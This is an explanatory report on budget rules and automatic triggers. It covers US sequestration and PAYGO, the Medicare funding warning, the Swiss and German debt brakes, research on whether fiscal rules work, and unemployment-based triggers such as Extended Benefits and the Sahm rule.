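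Congress and the president stopped keeping to the budget limits once a surplus removed the reason for them. For fiscal year 2000, they got around the caps on about $49 billion in spending authority. Nearly half was classified as "emergency" spending, which the caps did not cover, including money for the census, which the Constitution requires every ten years. They then raised the caps for 2001 and 2002. PAYGO required spending cuts of $10.5 billion for 2001 and $130.3 billion for 2002, mostly after large tax cuts, but Congress reset the balance to zero both times. In December 2002, it also cancelled the remaining balances.

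Even if Congress had allowed the 2002 cut, it would have fallen nearly $100 billion short of its target. OMB calculated that a full sequester could save at most $33.3 billion, because Congress had exempted or protected so many programmes.

### The cuts that happened in 2013

Congress returned to automatic cuts in the Budget Control Act of August 2011, again as part of a deal to raise the debt limit. The Act capped appropriations for ten years and assigned a committee of twelve legislators to find at least $1.2 trillion of further savings. If they failed, automatic cuts would save $1.2 trillion from 2013 to 2021. Under the formula, 18% of this was assumed to come from lower interest costs, which left $984 billion to cut, or about $109 billion a year. Defence would lose half of that, nearly $55 billion a year.

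The cuts were supposed to be so unpleasant that both parties would compromise. *Wiggle Room For Cuts?* (Oliveri, 2012) collected some of the reactions as the cuts approached. Senator Lindsey Graham called them "the most irresponsible approach to defense in modern times", and several Republicans quoted Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's comparison with "shooting ourselves in the head". But the committee had failed in November 2011 and the cuts were not due until January 2013, after an election, whereas negotiators in 1990 had faced a cut within weeks.

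In January 2013 Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion, to about $85 billion. They took effect on 1 March. Most defence programmes lost about 8% and most other appropriations 5%, while Medicare payments fell by 2%, the maximum the 2011 Act allowed. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* calls these cuts the first significant use of sequestration since 1986.

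The cuts survived because both parties disliked them but wanted different replacements. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Offsetting the Defense Sequester* described how Republicans wanted other spending cuts instead, while Democrats wanted some tax increases. Either party could block the other's replacement, which left the cuts in place. By contrast, when the EU voted on France and Germany in 2003, deadlock protected the governments that had broken the rule. An automatic response therefore has an advantage over one that needs a vote, as long as the people who could repeal it cannot agree on how to do so.

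They could agree on details. When air traffic controllers had to take unpaid leave in April 2013 and flights were delayed, Congress passed a remedy within a week. The larger relief took longer. From 2014 the law worked mainly through lower caps, and Belasco (2015), in *Defense Spending and the Budget Control Act Limits*, explains that the president had to make across-the-board cuts only if Congress exceeded them. Congress kept raising the caps so that it would not. The budget deals added:

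- about $63 billion for 2014 and 2015
- $80 billion for 2016 and 2017
- $296 billion for 2018 and 2019
- roughly $320 billion for 2020 and 2021

The 2018 deal came to almost $150 billion a year, more than the entire annual cut in the original formula.

The 2011 Act's cuts to benefit programmes, including the 2% cut to Medicare payments, are still in force. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, most recently in an appropriations act of 2026, according to the White House (2026). Extending a cut by a year or two creates savings on paper that can pay for something else now. The part of the penalty that lasted was small and predictable, and it became useful to Congress, which could have repealed it.

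### A scorecard that Congress erases

In 2010 Congress brought back pay-as-you-go in a permanent law. OMB keeps two running scorecards of how much new tax and benefit laws will add to the deficit, one over five years and one over ten, and spreads each total evenly across the years. If either scorecard shows a cost for the coming year when Congress ends its annual session, the president has 14 days to issue a mandatory order cutting benefit programmes.

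No president has ever had to order spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) describes how Congress avoided them. From 2010 to 2025, Congress passed 82 laws and kept some or all of their costs or savings off the scorecards used to determine whether cuts are required. The largest exclusion, $3.9 trillion over ten years, was for the 2012 law that made most of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent. Congress also erased the balances on the scorecards five times. In 2018 it removed net savings. In 2019 and 2020 it removed costs totaling less than $50 billion on the ten-year scorecard, followed by $2.4 trillion in December 2024 and $4.4 trillion in November 2025. The exclusions and erasures together come to $17 trillion over ten years.

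Congress has also postponed the automatic cuts. The American Rescue Plan, President Biden's 2021 pandemic relief law, added about $2 trillion to the PAYGO scorecard. Later laws deferred that balance before Congress erased it, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*.

The latest erasure followed President Trump's large tax and spending law of July 2025. Lynch and Saturno (2026) report two official estimates of the law, one that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and another that it would reduce them by $366 billion. The second estimate used a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as already permanent. Congress could perhaps have avoided a breach by insisting on that baseline for the scorecard, but OMB recorded the costs and Congress deleted them.

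The figures for all the laws of 2025 were $2.6 trillion over five years and $4.4 trillion over ten, which average $529 billion and $444 billion a year. The law requires a cut equal to the larger average. But the programmes open to cuts could supply at most $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. The president would have had to cut them as far as the law allowed, including 4% from Medicare, and would still have been more than $300 billion short.

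Neither party wanted that. Republicans had passed the July law without Democratic votes under a special Senate procedure, but erasing the scorecard required 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. They put the erasure into the funding bill that ended the government shutdown in November. "It was all about getting those 60 votes", Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute said in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. In January OMB (2026) reported that no cut was necessary because the balances were zero. The June edition of OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) still showed no balance carried over from earlier years.

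The 60-vote requirement should have made the automatic cut hard to repeal, and it gave the minority bargaining power. It didn't protect the cut, because Democrats who had opposed the July law didn't want Medicare cut to offset it. A harsher penalty would not have helped. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause once keeping it seemed to require a very large sacrifice, and Congress has needed only a sentence in an unrelated bill to cancel the cuts.

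The law may still have led legislators to find savings for smaller bills before anyone estimated their cost, though that would be difficult to observe. Since 2010, it has not been enforced against the laws that affect the deficit most.

### The Medicare funding warning

Medicare has a trigger with a much milder response. A 2003 law requires its trustees to calculate the share of its spending that will come from general taxation instead of its own payroll taxes, premiums and similar sources. If they project in two successive annual reports that this share will pass 45% within seven years, they issue a funding warning. Within 15 days of the next budget, the president must then send Congress a bill to deal with the problem, and Congress must consider it under faster procedures.

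The first warning came in 2007. President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill the following year, but the House suspended its fast-track procedures and the bill did not pass. Later presidents do not appear to have sent one. The trustees issued another warning in 2026, the ninth year in a row according to AARP (2026), which represents older Americans. They expected the share to pass 45% that same year, as McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare’s financial status* notes, so none of the seven years of notice remained. The president's deadline for responding to this warning falls in early 2027.

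The indicator has worked, and the trustees have reported it every time, even though they are hardly independent. The Medicare Trustees' *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026) lists four sitting trustees, all officials in the president's administration, and two vacant seats for members of the public. But a president who ignores the warning faces no consequences. The 45% line is also somewhat arbitrary, since Congress designed parts of Medicare to draw most of their money from general taxation, and crossing it doesn't stop anyone's treatment.

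In the same report, the trustees also project that the fund for hospital care will be unable to pay its bills in full in 2033, when its income would cover only 89% of costs. Hospitals and patients would notice the shortfall at once, and Congress has never let the fund run out.

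## Debt brakes in Switzerland and Germany, and the average effect of fiscal rules

Switzerland is the strongest case for numerical budget rules. Its federal government has worked under a "debt brake" since 2003, and by 2019 it had cut its debt by about a fifth. Germany adopted a similar rule in 2009. Its highest court enforced the rule in 2023, and its parliament loosened it sixteen months later.

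### The Swiss formula

From 1958 the Swiss constitution required the government to pay off its accumulated deficit but set no procedure for doing so. In the 1990s the federal debt nearly tripled within nine years, to more than 100 billion Swiss francs, according to *The Swiss debt brake* (2013) by the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet. In December 2001, 84.7% of voters approved the debt brake, with a clear majority in every canton.

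The rule limits spending in each year's budget:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × k, where k = trend GDP ÷ actual GDP.

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in neither a boom nor a slump. k is above 1 in a slump, so the government may borrow, and below 1 in a boom, so it must run a surplus. Over a business cycle the deficits and surpluses should cancel out, which keeps the debt constant in francs and shrinks it relative to a growing economy.

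For 2027 the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) puts k at 1.007, because the Administration expects output to be 0.7% below trend. The government may therefore run an ordinary deficit of CHF 653 million, which implies revenue of about CHF 93 billion. It planned a deficit of CHF 469 million, about CHF 185 million below the limit. If output had been 1% above trend, the debt brake would have required a surplus of about CHF 930 million on the same revenue.

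Nobody can observe trend GDP, so k depends on a statistical method, which the law does not specify. In the first year, k reflected only about 40% of a change in the GDP forecast, which made the rule too strict in a downturn. Officials switched to a method that reflects about 80%.

### Correcting a miss

Officials recalculate the ceiling after the year ends, using actual revenue and newer GDP figures. They record the difference between this ceiling and actual spending in the "compensation account", a running tally that holds no money. If revenue in 2027 were CHF 1 billion below forecast, while k stayed the same and the government spent what it had planned, the ceiling would fall by CHF 1,007 million. The planned margin of CHF 185 million would become an overrun of about CHF 820 million.

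If the account is in deficit, the government must make up the shortfall over several years by spending less than the formula otherwise allows. If the deficit exceeds 6% of annual spending, the government must eliminate the excess within three years. Gramm–Rudman–Hollings required no such correction.

The Federal Council wanted surpluses in the account to raise later ceilings, but parliament decided to use them to reduce debt. Departments usually spend less than their budgets allow, so the debt tends to fall, although the constitution only requires the government to stabilise it. The economist Marius Brülhart, who favours relaxing the rules, told Swissinfo that the brake was "the strictest in the world".

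An escape clause lets a qualified majority in both chambers approve spending above the ceiling for events beyond the government's control, such as a natural disaster or a severe recession. The original law did not require the government to offset this spending later. Parliament added that requirement in 2010 by creating a second tally, the amortisation account, which the government must balance within six years.

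### Swiss debt since 2003

The figures below come from the Federal Council, the Swiss government's *The debt brake* and, for 2023, Swissinfo's *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake*.

| Year | Gross federal debt (CHF billion) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 124 |
| 2005 | 130 |
| 2012 | 112 |
| 2019 | about 97 |
| 2022 | 120 |
| 2023 | 127 |

Relative to GDP, the debt fell from 27.5% in 2003 to 19% in 2012.

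Parliament had to ease the rule almost immediately. Revenue in 2002 was about CHF 4 billion below budget, and the government found it had a large deficit even after allowing for the weak economy. Eliminating the deficit in one year would have deepened the recession, so Parliament raised the spending ceiling by CHF 3 billion for 2004 and reduced this extra allowance by CHF 1 billion a year. Parliament had redefined the limit, but with a fixed end date, and the government balanced its underlying budget by 2006.

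Parliament changed the rule again after the pandemic, for which the government had made CHF 30 billion available. Repaying that within six years would have taken CHF 5 billion a year, so parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Both times it amended ordinary law without changing the constitutional text that voters had approved.

The government also used the escape clause every year from 2020 to 2026, most recently for refugees from Ukraine, for whom the 2026 budget included CHF 470 million of extraordinary spending. The Federal Council had conceded in 2013 that "uncontrollable" leaves room for political interpretation, and applying it to the fifth year of a war interprets the word broadly. From 2027 the refugee costs count towards the ordinary ceiling.

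### Did the rule do the work?

Switzerland might have borrowed little even without its debt brake. The 85% of voters who approved it may already have disliked public debt. Raising the main federal taxes also requires a constitutional amendment and a popular vote, which discourages spending.

Swiss politicians still seem to take for granted that spending is tied to revenue. On 2 December 2026 the upper chamber voted to let a new armaments fund start before the government had secured the extra value-added tax meant to pay for it. Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* (2026) reports that if the tax increase fails, the fund's maximum will shrink by CHF 800 million a year. The next day the lower chamber rejected the whole 2027 budget by 113 votes to 65. *Stundenlange Diskussionen für die Katz* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the right-wing Swiss People's Party,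 which joined the left in voting it down, had demanded legally impossible cuts.

But preferences alone did not prevent the borrowing of the 1990s, when the constitution already called for debt reduction. Federal spending grew by 2.3% a year in the decade before the brake and 2.4% in the decade after, while economic growth rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. The brake did not slow spending, but it probably stopped the government from spending the extra revenue that came with faster growth, which the government had done in the boom of the late 1980s. Cantons and communes also reduced their debt ratios in those years, so economic growth explains some of the fall in debt.

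Economists have tried to separate the two with the synthetic control method. They combine other countries into an artificial Switzerland that resembles the real one before 2003, then compare the two afterwards. The results vary enormously:

- Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, found that the brake lowered the debt ratio by an average of 2.5 percentage points up to 2010. They found no sign that the government had pushed debt onto the cantons or cut investment.
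- Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, estimated that it improved the budget balance by an average of 3.6 percentage points over five years.
- Asatryan and colleagues put the reduction in debt at around 30% of GDP, as Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, reports.

The larger estimates are hard to believe. Federal spending was about a tenth of GDP, so an improvement of 3.6% of GDP would equal about a third of the federal budget. A debt reduction of 30% of GDP is more than the federal debt in 2003. Comparing Switzerland with an artificial Switzerland made from countries that suffered more in the 2008 crisis would make the brake's effect look large even if it had done little. The lowest of the three estimates is the most plausible, and it is modest.

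*Sustainable Fiscal Policy in a Federal System* (2004) compared all 26 Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and found that direct democracy was associated with lower spending, and fiscal constraints with lower deficits. *Effects of Fiscal Rules* (2016) found little evasion of the cantonal debt brakes and a stronger effect on the budget balance that each brake targeted. This suggests that the rules themselves mattered, because a general dislike of debt should reduce every measure of the deficit. However, Salvi and colleagues caution that differences in culture, enforceability and political institutions may limit what other countries can learn from Switzerland.

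### Germany's version

Germany wrote its debt brake into its constitution in July 2009, and it took effect in 2011 with a transition period. The federal government may run a structural deficit of up to 0.35% of GDP, or about €15 billion in 2024. The states originally had no such allowance.

The German government may borrow more in a slump. Philippa Sigl-Gloeckner, an economist who has long criticised the brake, explained the calculation to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Officials estimate how far output is below its potential and multiply the gap by 0.203, so each euro of shortfall permits about 20 cents of extra borrowing. For 2025 the allowance was €18.2 billion, which implies a gap of about €90 billion. Nobody can observe potential output, so the allowance depends on an estimate, as it does in Switzerland.

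A majority of the Bundestag's members can suspend the limit in an emergency, as they did for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Governments also set up special funds that could borrow separately. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government wanted to spend more on the armed forces than the brake allowed, so parliament amended the constitution to create a separate €100 billion fund.

Germany's public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, helped by low interest rates and steady growth. Critics say the debt brake reduced public investment. A synthetic-control study by Feld and colleagues found no effect on investment, but Muehlenweg (2024), in *Die Schuldenbremse*, argues that Germany did not meet the method's conditions. A refined version pointed to lower investment, but by the same argument it cannot settle the question either.

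### The court's ruling

In 2021 the German government had emergency permission to borrow for the pandemic but did not need all of it. Early in 2022, a new coalition under Olaf Scholz moved €60 billion of the unused permission into a climate fund for later years. The opposition Christian Democrats sued.

On 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court voided the transfer for three reasons. The government had not adequately explained how climate spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency. The government also could not carry permission for emergency borrowing over from one year to another. Finally, parliament had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

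The government lost €60 billion that it had already planned to spend. It ended a subsidy for electric cars early and reduced tax relief on farmers' diesel, which set off large protests. It also had parliament retroactively declare an emergency for 2023, because the ruling cast doubt on other borrowing that year. Arguments over the next budget helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

Few numerical limits on government have had such a clear effect. The German government could borrow only with a valid law, and the court could strike that law down without anyone else's vote. In 2004, by contrast, sanctions required a vote by finance ministers, which the European Court of Justice could not compel.

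### The 2025 amendment

The Christian Democrats, who had won the lawsuit, won the February 2025 election after campaigning to keep the brake. Within weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats and Greens to change it. They held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag, on 18 March, because parties that might block the amendment would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Deutschland lockert seine Schuldenbremse*, the amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit, allowed the states a combined structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP, and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The fund equals more than thirty years of the federal government's ordinary borrowing allowance. If defence spending reaches 3.5% of GDP, the exempt part will be about seven times that annual allowance.

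Germany redefined the rule by the proper procedure, with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. It had a serious reason, since it could no longer be sure of American protection. But the politicians who changed the rule were about to govern under it, and they held the vote in the last parliament where they could be confident of winning.

The effect on borrowing was large. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, calculated in its *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026* that the government planned to borrow almost a third of what it would spend in 2026. The office expected more than €850 billion of new debt from 2025 to 2029, and interest payments of nearly 12% of the budget by 2029.

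Some of the new fund replaces ordinary budget spending. Hoeslinger (2025) found that the government had moved major investment projects from the core budget into the fund. The states are to receive €100 billion of it. Potrafke complained to the Bundestag that the bill, unlike an earlier draft, did not require them to use this money for additional investment.

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has proposed tightening the rule again. The government would have to pay for a growing share of defence without borrowing, until only defence spending above 4% of GDP was exempt. That would require another constitutional amendment. The EU's rules may become the tighter constraint. The economist Dirk Meyer told the Bundestag that Germany could not comply with them in the long run if it fully used its new freedom to borrow. The Stability Council, which monitors federal and state budgets, expected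 Germany to stay within its EU spending path through 2029, given the allowance for defence, but called the trends in deficits and debt worrying.

### Why prudent countries distort the averages

Many other countries have such rules. The International Monetary Fund's dataset covers 106 countries from 1985 to 2021, according to Potrafke. In 2021, 93 of them had a rule on the budget balance, 85 on debt, 55 on spending and 17 on revenue, often in combination.

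Countries with fiscal rules have smaller deficits on average, but cautious countries are also more likely to adopt rules. Suppose ten cautious countries run deficits of 1% of GDP and ten others run deficits of 4%, whether or not they have a rule. Eight of the cautious countries adopt a rule, and so do two of the others. The average deficit is then 1.6% among countries with rules and 3.4% among those without. The rules appear to reduce deficits by 1.8% of GDP, even though they have no effect in this example.

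The timing of a rule's adoption can also distort estimates of its effect. A government may adopt a rule during a crisis, when its deficit is unusually large, or after it has already made painful cuts and wants to preserve them.

*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2016) combined the results of 30 studies. Overall, the rules seemed to restrain governments, but the evidence was weaker in studies that dealt more carefully with these problems. Journal articles were also more likely than working papers to report a significant effect, which suggests that some disappointing results never reached a journal. In the published version (2018), the effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards after correcting for both biases.

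Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, studied 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. When they compared each country with itself over time, fiscal rules were associated with budget balances that were better by 1.3% of GDP. Controlling for worldwide shocks reduced the estimate by 30%, and controlling for each country's recent deficits brought it down to 0.8% of GDP.

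Caselli and Reynaud then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a country adopts a rule but should not otherwise affect its deficit. They chose the number of neighbouring countries with rules, since governments copy each other. A neighbour's rule raised the chance of adoption by around 10%. The estimated effect was slightly larger than before, but so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero. They write in their abstract that the positive link "disappears", which is too strong. The method uses only the small part of adoption that neighbours explain, which removes bias but also discards much of the information, so the average effect remains unknown.

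Potrafke is more optimistic. He concludes that rules reduce deficits, spending and borrowing costs. He also cites his finding with Gründler that constitutional rules raise GDP by around 15% in the long run, which is a very large effect for a budget law. He acknowledges that many of the studies he surveys report correlations. The Initiative New Social Market Economy, a lobby group funded by German employers, helped pay for the survey.

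The most convincing study in his survey concerns Italian towns. The central government imposed budget limits on them in 1999, then relaxed the limits in 2001 for towns with fewer than 5,000 people. Grembi and colleagues compared towns just below that size with towns just above it. Deficits rose by around 30% over four years in the towns where the limits were relaxed. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the limits had clearly held deficits down. But a higher authority enforced them, so the result is a poor guide to whether a national government or a company would keep to limits it set for itself.

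### Which features matter

The design of a fiscal rule seems to matter more than having one. Caselli and Reynaud repeated their analysis with an index of design that runs from 0 for no rule to 1 for a very good one. Moving from a relatively weak rule to a relatively strong one improved the budget balance by a statistically significant 0.64% of GDP. The effect lost significance when they excluded European countries, which have most of the strong rules. The index also covers only what the rules require on paper, not whether governments enforced them.

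A firm legal basis appears to help. Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann (2016) found that debt was about 11% of GDP lower after countries put balanced-budget rules in their constitutions, though enforcement may depend on the quality of a country's democratic institutions. Selection is a particular worry here because a country needs broad agreement to amend its constitution. Germany's experience suggests how a constitutional rule can restrain borrowing, since a court could void a budget and politicians needed two-thirds majorities to borrow more.

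Checking results as well as plans also helps. Many American states require only that the governor propose a balanced budget or that the legislature pass one, while 24 also forbid carrying a deficit into the next year. According to Potrafke, Bohn and Inman found that deficits were about $100 per person lower in states with that prohibition. The Swiss compensation account is also based on results, but it allows more time to correct a miss.

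Fiscal councils are independent bodies that assess a government's budgets and forecasts. Potrafke cites a study by Maltritz and Wüste which found that strict rules were associated with larger budget surpluses before interest payments, especially in countries whose councils had broad powers to comment. A council makes it harder for a government to meet a limit by using an optimistic forecast, but someone still has to act on the council's findings.

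Two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules had escape clauses before the pandemic. Ardanaz and colleagues studied 75 countries and found that governments cutting their deficits reduced public investment only where the rules were inflexible. They counted a rule as flexible if it had a well-defined escape clause, allowed for the business cycle or excluded investment, so the study does not isolate the effect of escape clauses. Switzerland's seven years of extraordinary spending show how a government can keep using an escape clause after the original emergency has ended, but the duty to offset the spending later gives parliament a reason to stop.

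The evidence that simplicity helps is the weakest. Case studies that Caselli and Reynaud cite suggest that successful rules are easy to understand and monitor, but their index does not measure this. Simplicity also conflicts with flexibility. Anybody can compare a deficit with the EU's 3% limit, which does not adjust for recessions. The Swiss ceiling does adjust, but a voter who can multiply revenue by k still has to trust the finance ministry's estimate of k.

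## Unemployment triggers already tried in benefits and monetary policy

The Swiss debt brake lets the government borrow more as the economy weakens, without anyone declaring a recession. Taxes and benefits in most rich countries work similarly. The United States also has a benefit programme that starts at particular unemployment rates, and two central banks once tied their interest rates to a particular unemployment rate. Independent statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month, but the triggers based on it have a mixed record.

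### Stabilizers without a threshold

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week, pays $200 in tax, then loses the job and gets $400 in benefits. Earnings fall by $1,000, but spendable income falls by only $400, from $800 to $400. The tax and benefit system has absorbed 60% of the loss. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilizers. Their total response grows with each job lost, so there is no threshold to argue about.

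Dolls, Fuest and Peichl estimated in 2012 that taxes and benefits would absorb 38% of a uniform fall in incomes in the EU and 32% in the United States. They would absorb 47% and 34% if the same loss came from unemployment. The effect on the whole economy is smaller, because people don't spend all the income this preserves. Auerbach and Feenberg had earlier estimated that US federal taxes offset only about 8% of a shock to GDP.

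Ordinary unemployment benefits run out after 26 weeks in most American states. Many people need longer to find work in a recession, so in 1970 Congress added a second programme with a numerical trigger.

### How Extended Benefits switch on

The Extended Benefits programme pays for up to 13 or 20 more weeks once someone has used up their regular benefits. The federal government and the state normally split the cost. The programme uses two indicators. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The total unemployment rate is the familiar figure from household surveys, which also counts jobless people who get no benefits.

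The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) gives the current triggers. Only the first is compulsory for states.

| Trigger | Level | Look-back test | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Insured rate of at least 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of at least 6% | None | Up to 13 |
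| Optional | Total rate of at least 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Part of the same option | Total rate of at least 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 |

The look-back tests confine the programme to downturns, so a state with permanently high unemployment doesn't pay extended benefits for ever. But they also cut off help in a long slump. If a state's total unemployment rate doubles from 5% to 10% and stays there, its rate is 200% of the earlier rate for the first two years. After that, both comparison rates are also 10%, so the ratio drops to 100%. Benefits then end at once, even for claimants with weeks of benefits left, although jobs are no easier to find.

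### California from 2009 to 2012

California began paying extended benefits in February 2009. By the summer of 2011, its three-month average unemployment rate was 12.0%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011). That was 97% of the rate a year earlier and 103% of the rate two years earlier, so California failed the ordinary look-back test, which would have required a rate of about 12.8%.

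Congress had anticipated this in December 2010 by temporarily letting states also compare their unemployment rates with those from three years earlier. California's rate was 167% of its 2008 level, so its claimants kept their 20 weeks. The same notice shows 33 states and the District of Columbia paying extended benefits, but only Idaho and the District would have qualified under the usual two-year comparison.

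Adding a third comparison year helped only until that year also fell within the slump. In spring 2012 California's unemployment rate was about 11%, so the state could pass the 110% test only if one of its three earlier rates was 10% or lower. But the rate had been above 10% for more than three years, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *230,000 Long-Term Unemployed Lost Jobless Benefits This Week* (2012). Payments stopped in the week ending 12 May. This affected 93,000 Californians, according to the Associated Press' *For chronically unemployed, more bad news in Calif* (2012).

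Seven other states failed the test at the same time. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted 25 states that had stopped paying benefits since January and more than 400,000 people who had lost them. Nevada followed in July with unemployment at 11.7%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. In California, some new claimants could get ten more weeks of benefits from a separate emergency programme, which partly offset the loss.

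The trigger failed to fire because its formula required unemployment to be both high and rising. The unemployment data were accurate, and gaming played no part.

### Why the insured rate registers so little

In that October 2011 notice, every state whose trigger was on had qualified through its total unemployment rate, and none through its insured unemployment rate. Nevada had the highest total rate of any state, at 12.9%, but its insured rate was only 3.5%.

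One reason is that the insured rate counts only people who claim regular benefits, so it drops when they use those benefits up, which is when they need the extension. States have made this worse by shortening regular benefits, to a maximum of 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. Shorter regular benefits can also shrink the extension, which normally lasts half the regular maximum, up to 13 weeks. A state with a 12-week maximum therefore offers six extra weeks.

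The insured unemployment rate leaves out many jobless people. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that states generally exclude gig workers, the self-employed and many people looking for a first job. It also cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. In 1981, Congress had made the trigger harder to reach by raising the required insured rate from 4% to 5%.

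A state can avoid much of this problem by adopting the optional total-rate trigger, but many have not. In October 2011 Mississippi had unemployment of 10.4% and paid no extended benefits, while Kansas paid them at 6.6%. Mississippi had no total-rate trigger in its law, and its insured rate was only 3.1%. Puerto Rico, with unemployment of 15.5%, paid no extended benefits for the same reason.

States have a financial motive not to adopt the optional total-rate trigger, since they normally pay half the cost of the extra benefits. In 2009 Congress temporarily offered to pay almost all of the cost, partly to persuade states to adopt the trigger. It made a similar offer during the pandemic, and the Congressional Research Service reports that 13 states then adopted the trigger with a clause ending it when the federal money ended.

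Arizona did not have the optional trigger in 2020. It began paying extended benefits in June, after mass layoffs raised its insured unemployment rate, but that rate had fallen to 4.78% by early December. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) listed 12 December as the end date. Arizona's total unemployment rate was 6.9%, 1.5 times its level a year earlier, which would have been enough to continue benefits under the optional trigger. The notice issued two weeks later, after the benefits had stopped, listed a total rate of 7.4%.

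### Congress in 2008 and 2020

Because Extended Benefits has done so little, Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. The programme it created in 2008 ran until December 2013. By 2012 it offered up to 53 weeks on top of regular and extended benefits, and at their most generous the three together paid for 99 weeks.

In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs, Congress created three more programmes. One added $600 a week to everyone's benefits, another provided extra weeks, and a third covered self-employed and gig workers. Together they eventually paid out about $660 billion. No state trigger could have raised weekly payments or covered new groups of workers, because Extended Benefits only lengthens the payments of people who already qualify.

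Congress had more trouble keeping support in place. The $600 supplement ran out in late July 2020, when national unemployment was still above 10%, and legislators didn't agree on a $300 replacement until December. President Trump used disaster-relief powers to cover six of the weeks in between. Congress had set a fixed end date for the supplement, but it could have tied the end to the unemployment rate instead. A trigger would have been more useful for deciding when to end support than when to start it, although ending support is also where Extended Benefits had failed in 2012.

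### Extensions that rested on wrong figures

A trigger uses the first available estimate of unemployment, which statisticians often revise later. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses these revisions to study whether longer benefits cause unemployment. The question is hard to answer directly because states offer longer benefits when unemployment is high, so the two would go together even if benefits had no effect on jobs.

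Their method was to compare the benefits a state actually offered with those it would have offered if officials had known the revised figures:

benefit error = weeks offered on the first figures − weeks due on the revised figures.

In April 2013, for example, Louisiana and Wisconsin both had 6.9% unemployment according to revised figures. But Louisiana's rate was first estimated at 5.9%, just under a 6% threshold in the emergency programme, so its claimants got 14 fewer weeks of benefits than Wisconsin's. This difference came from a data error rather than the state of the two economies. If longer benefits caused a lot of unemployment, states whose unemployment was first overestimated should have done worse afterwards than similar states without such an error.

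States that extended benefits because of an error did not do much worse. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues concluded that all the weeks of benefits added during and after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The national rate had peaked at 10%. Hagedorn and colleagues had found a much larger effect by comparing counties on either side of state borders. A possible objection to the revisions method is that employers respond to how long they expect benefits to last, and an extension caused by an error may not last long.

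If the low estimate is right, a false alarm in this programme does little harm beyond the cost of the payments. Missing a downturn is worse, since someone in a state in Louisiana's position loses more than three months of income because of a statistical error. This is a good reason to set a low threshold, at least where the response is as mild as this one.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm was an economist at the Federal Reserve when she designed a trigger that depends only on change. Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the government should automatically send money to households once

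current three-month average unemployment − its lowest value in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

Averaging over three months removes some of the random variation in the monthly figures. Sahm preferred a trigger based on the change in unemployment to one based on its level because the unemployment rate in a healthy economy shifts over the decades. A rate of 5.5% might signal trouble in one decade and a strong labour market in another.

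The first payments would total 0.7% of GDP. Every adult would receive the same amount, and parents would receive an extra half payment for each child. If unemployment rose by 2 points or more, a second round would follow a year later. After that, the payments would shrink as unemployment fell. For example, if unemployment had gone from 5% to a peak of 10% and was back at 9%, the payments would be (9 − 5 − 2) ÷ (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds of the original amount.

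Sahm tested the rule on the figures that policymakers had at the time. It would have fired within four months of the start of all six recessions from 1973 to 2009, and only during or just after a recession. The committee of economists that officially dates American recessions usually takes much longer to announce that one has begun. But six recessions is a small sample, and Sahm chose the 0.5-point threshold knowing what had happened in them.

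The rule also would not always have been faster than Congress. It would have fired in April 2008, but Congress had already passed tax rebates in February, and households began to receive them in May. The automatic payments would have mattered more later, because the last broad tax cut of that period expired at the start of 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 points above its pre-recession level.

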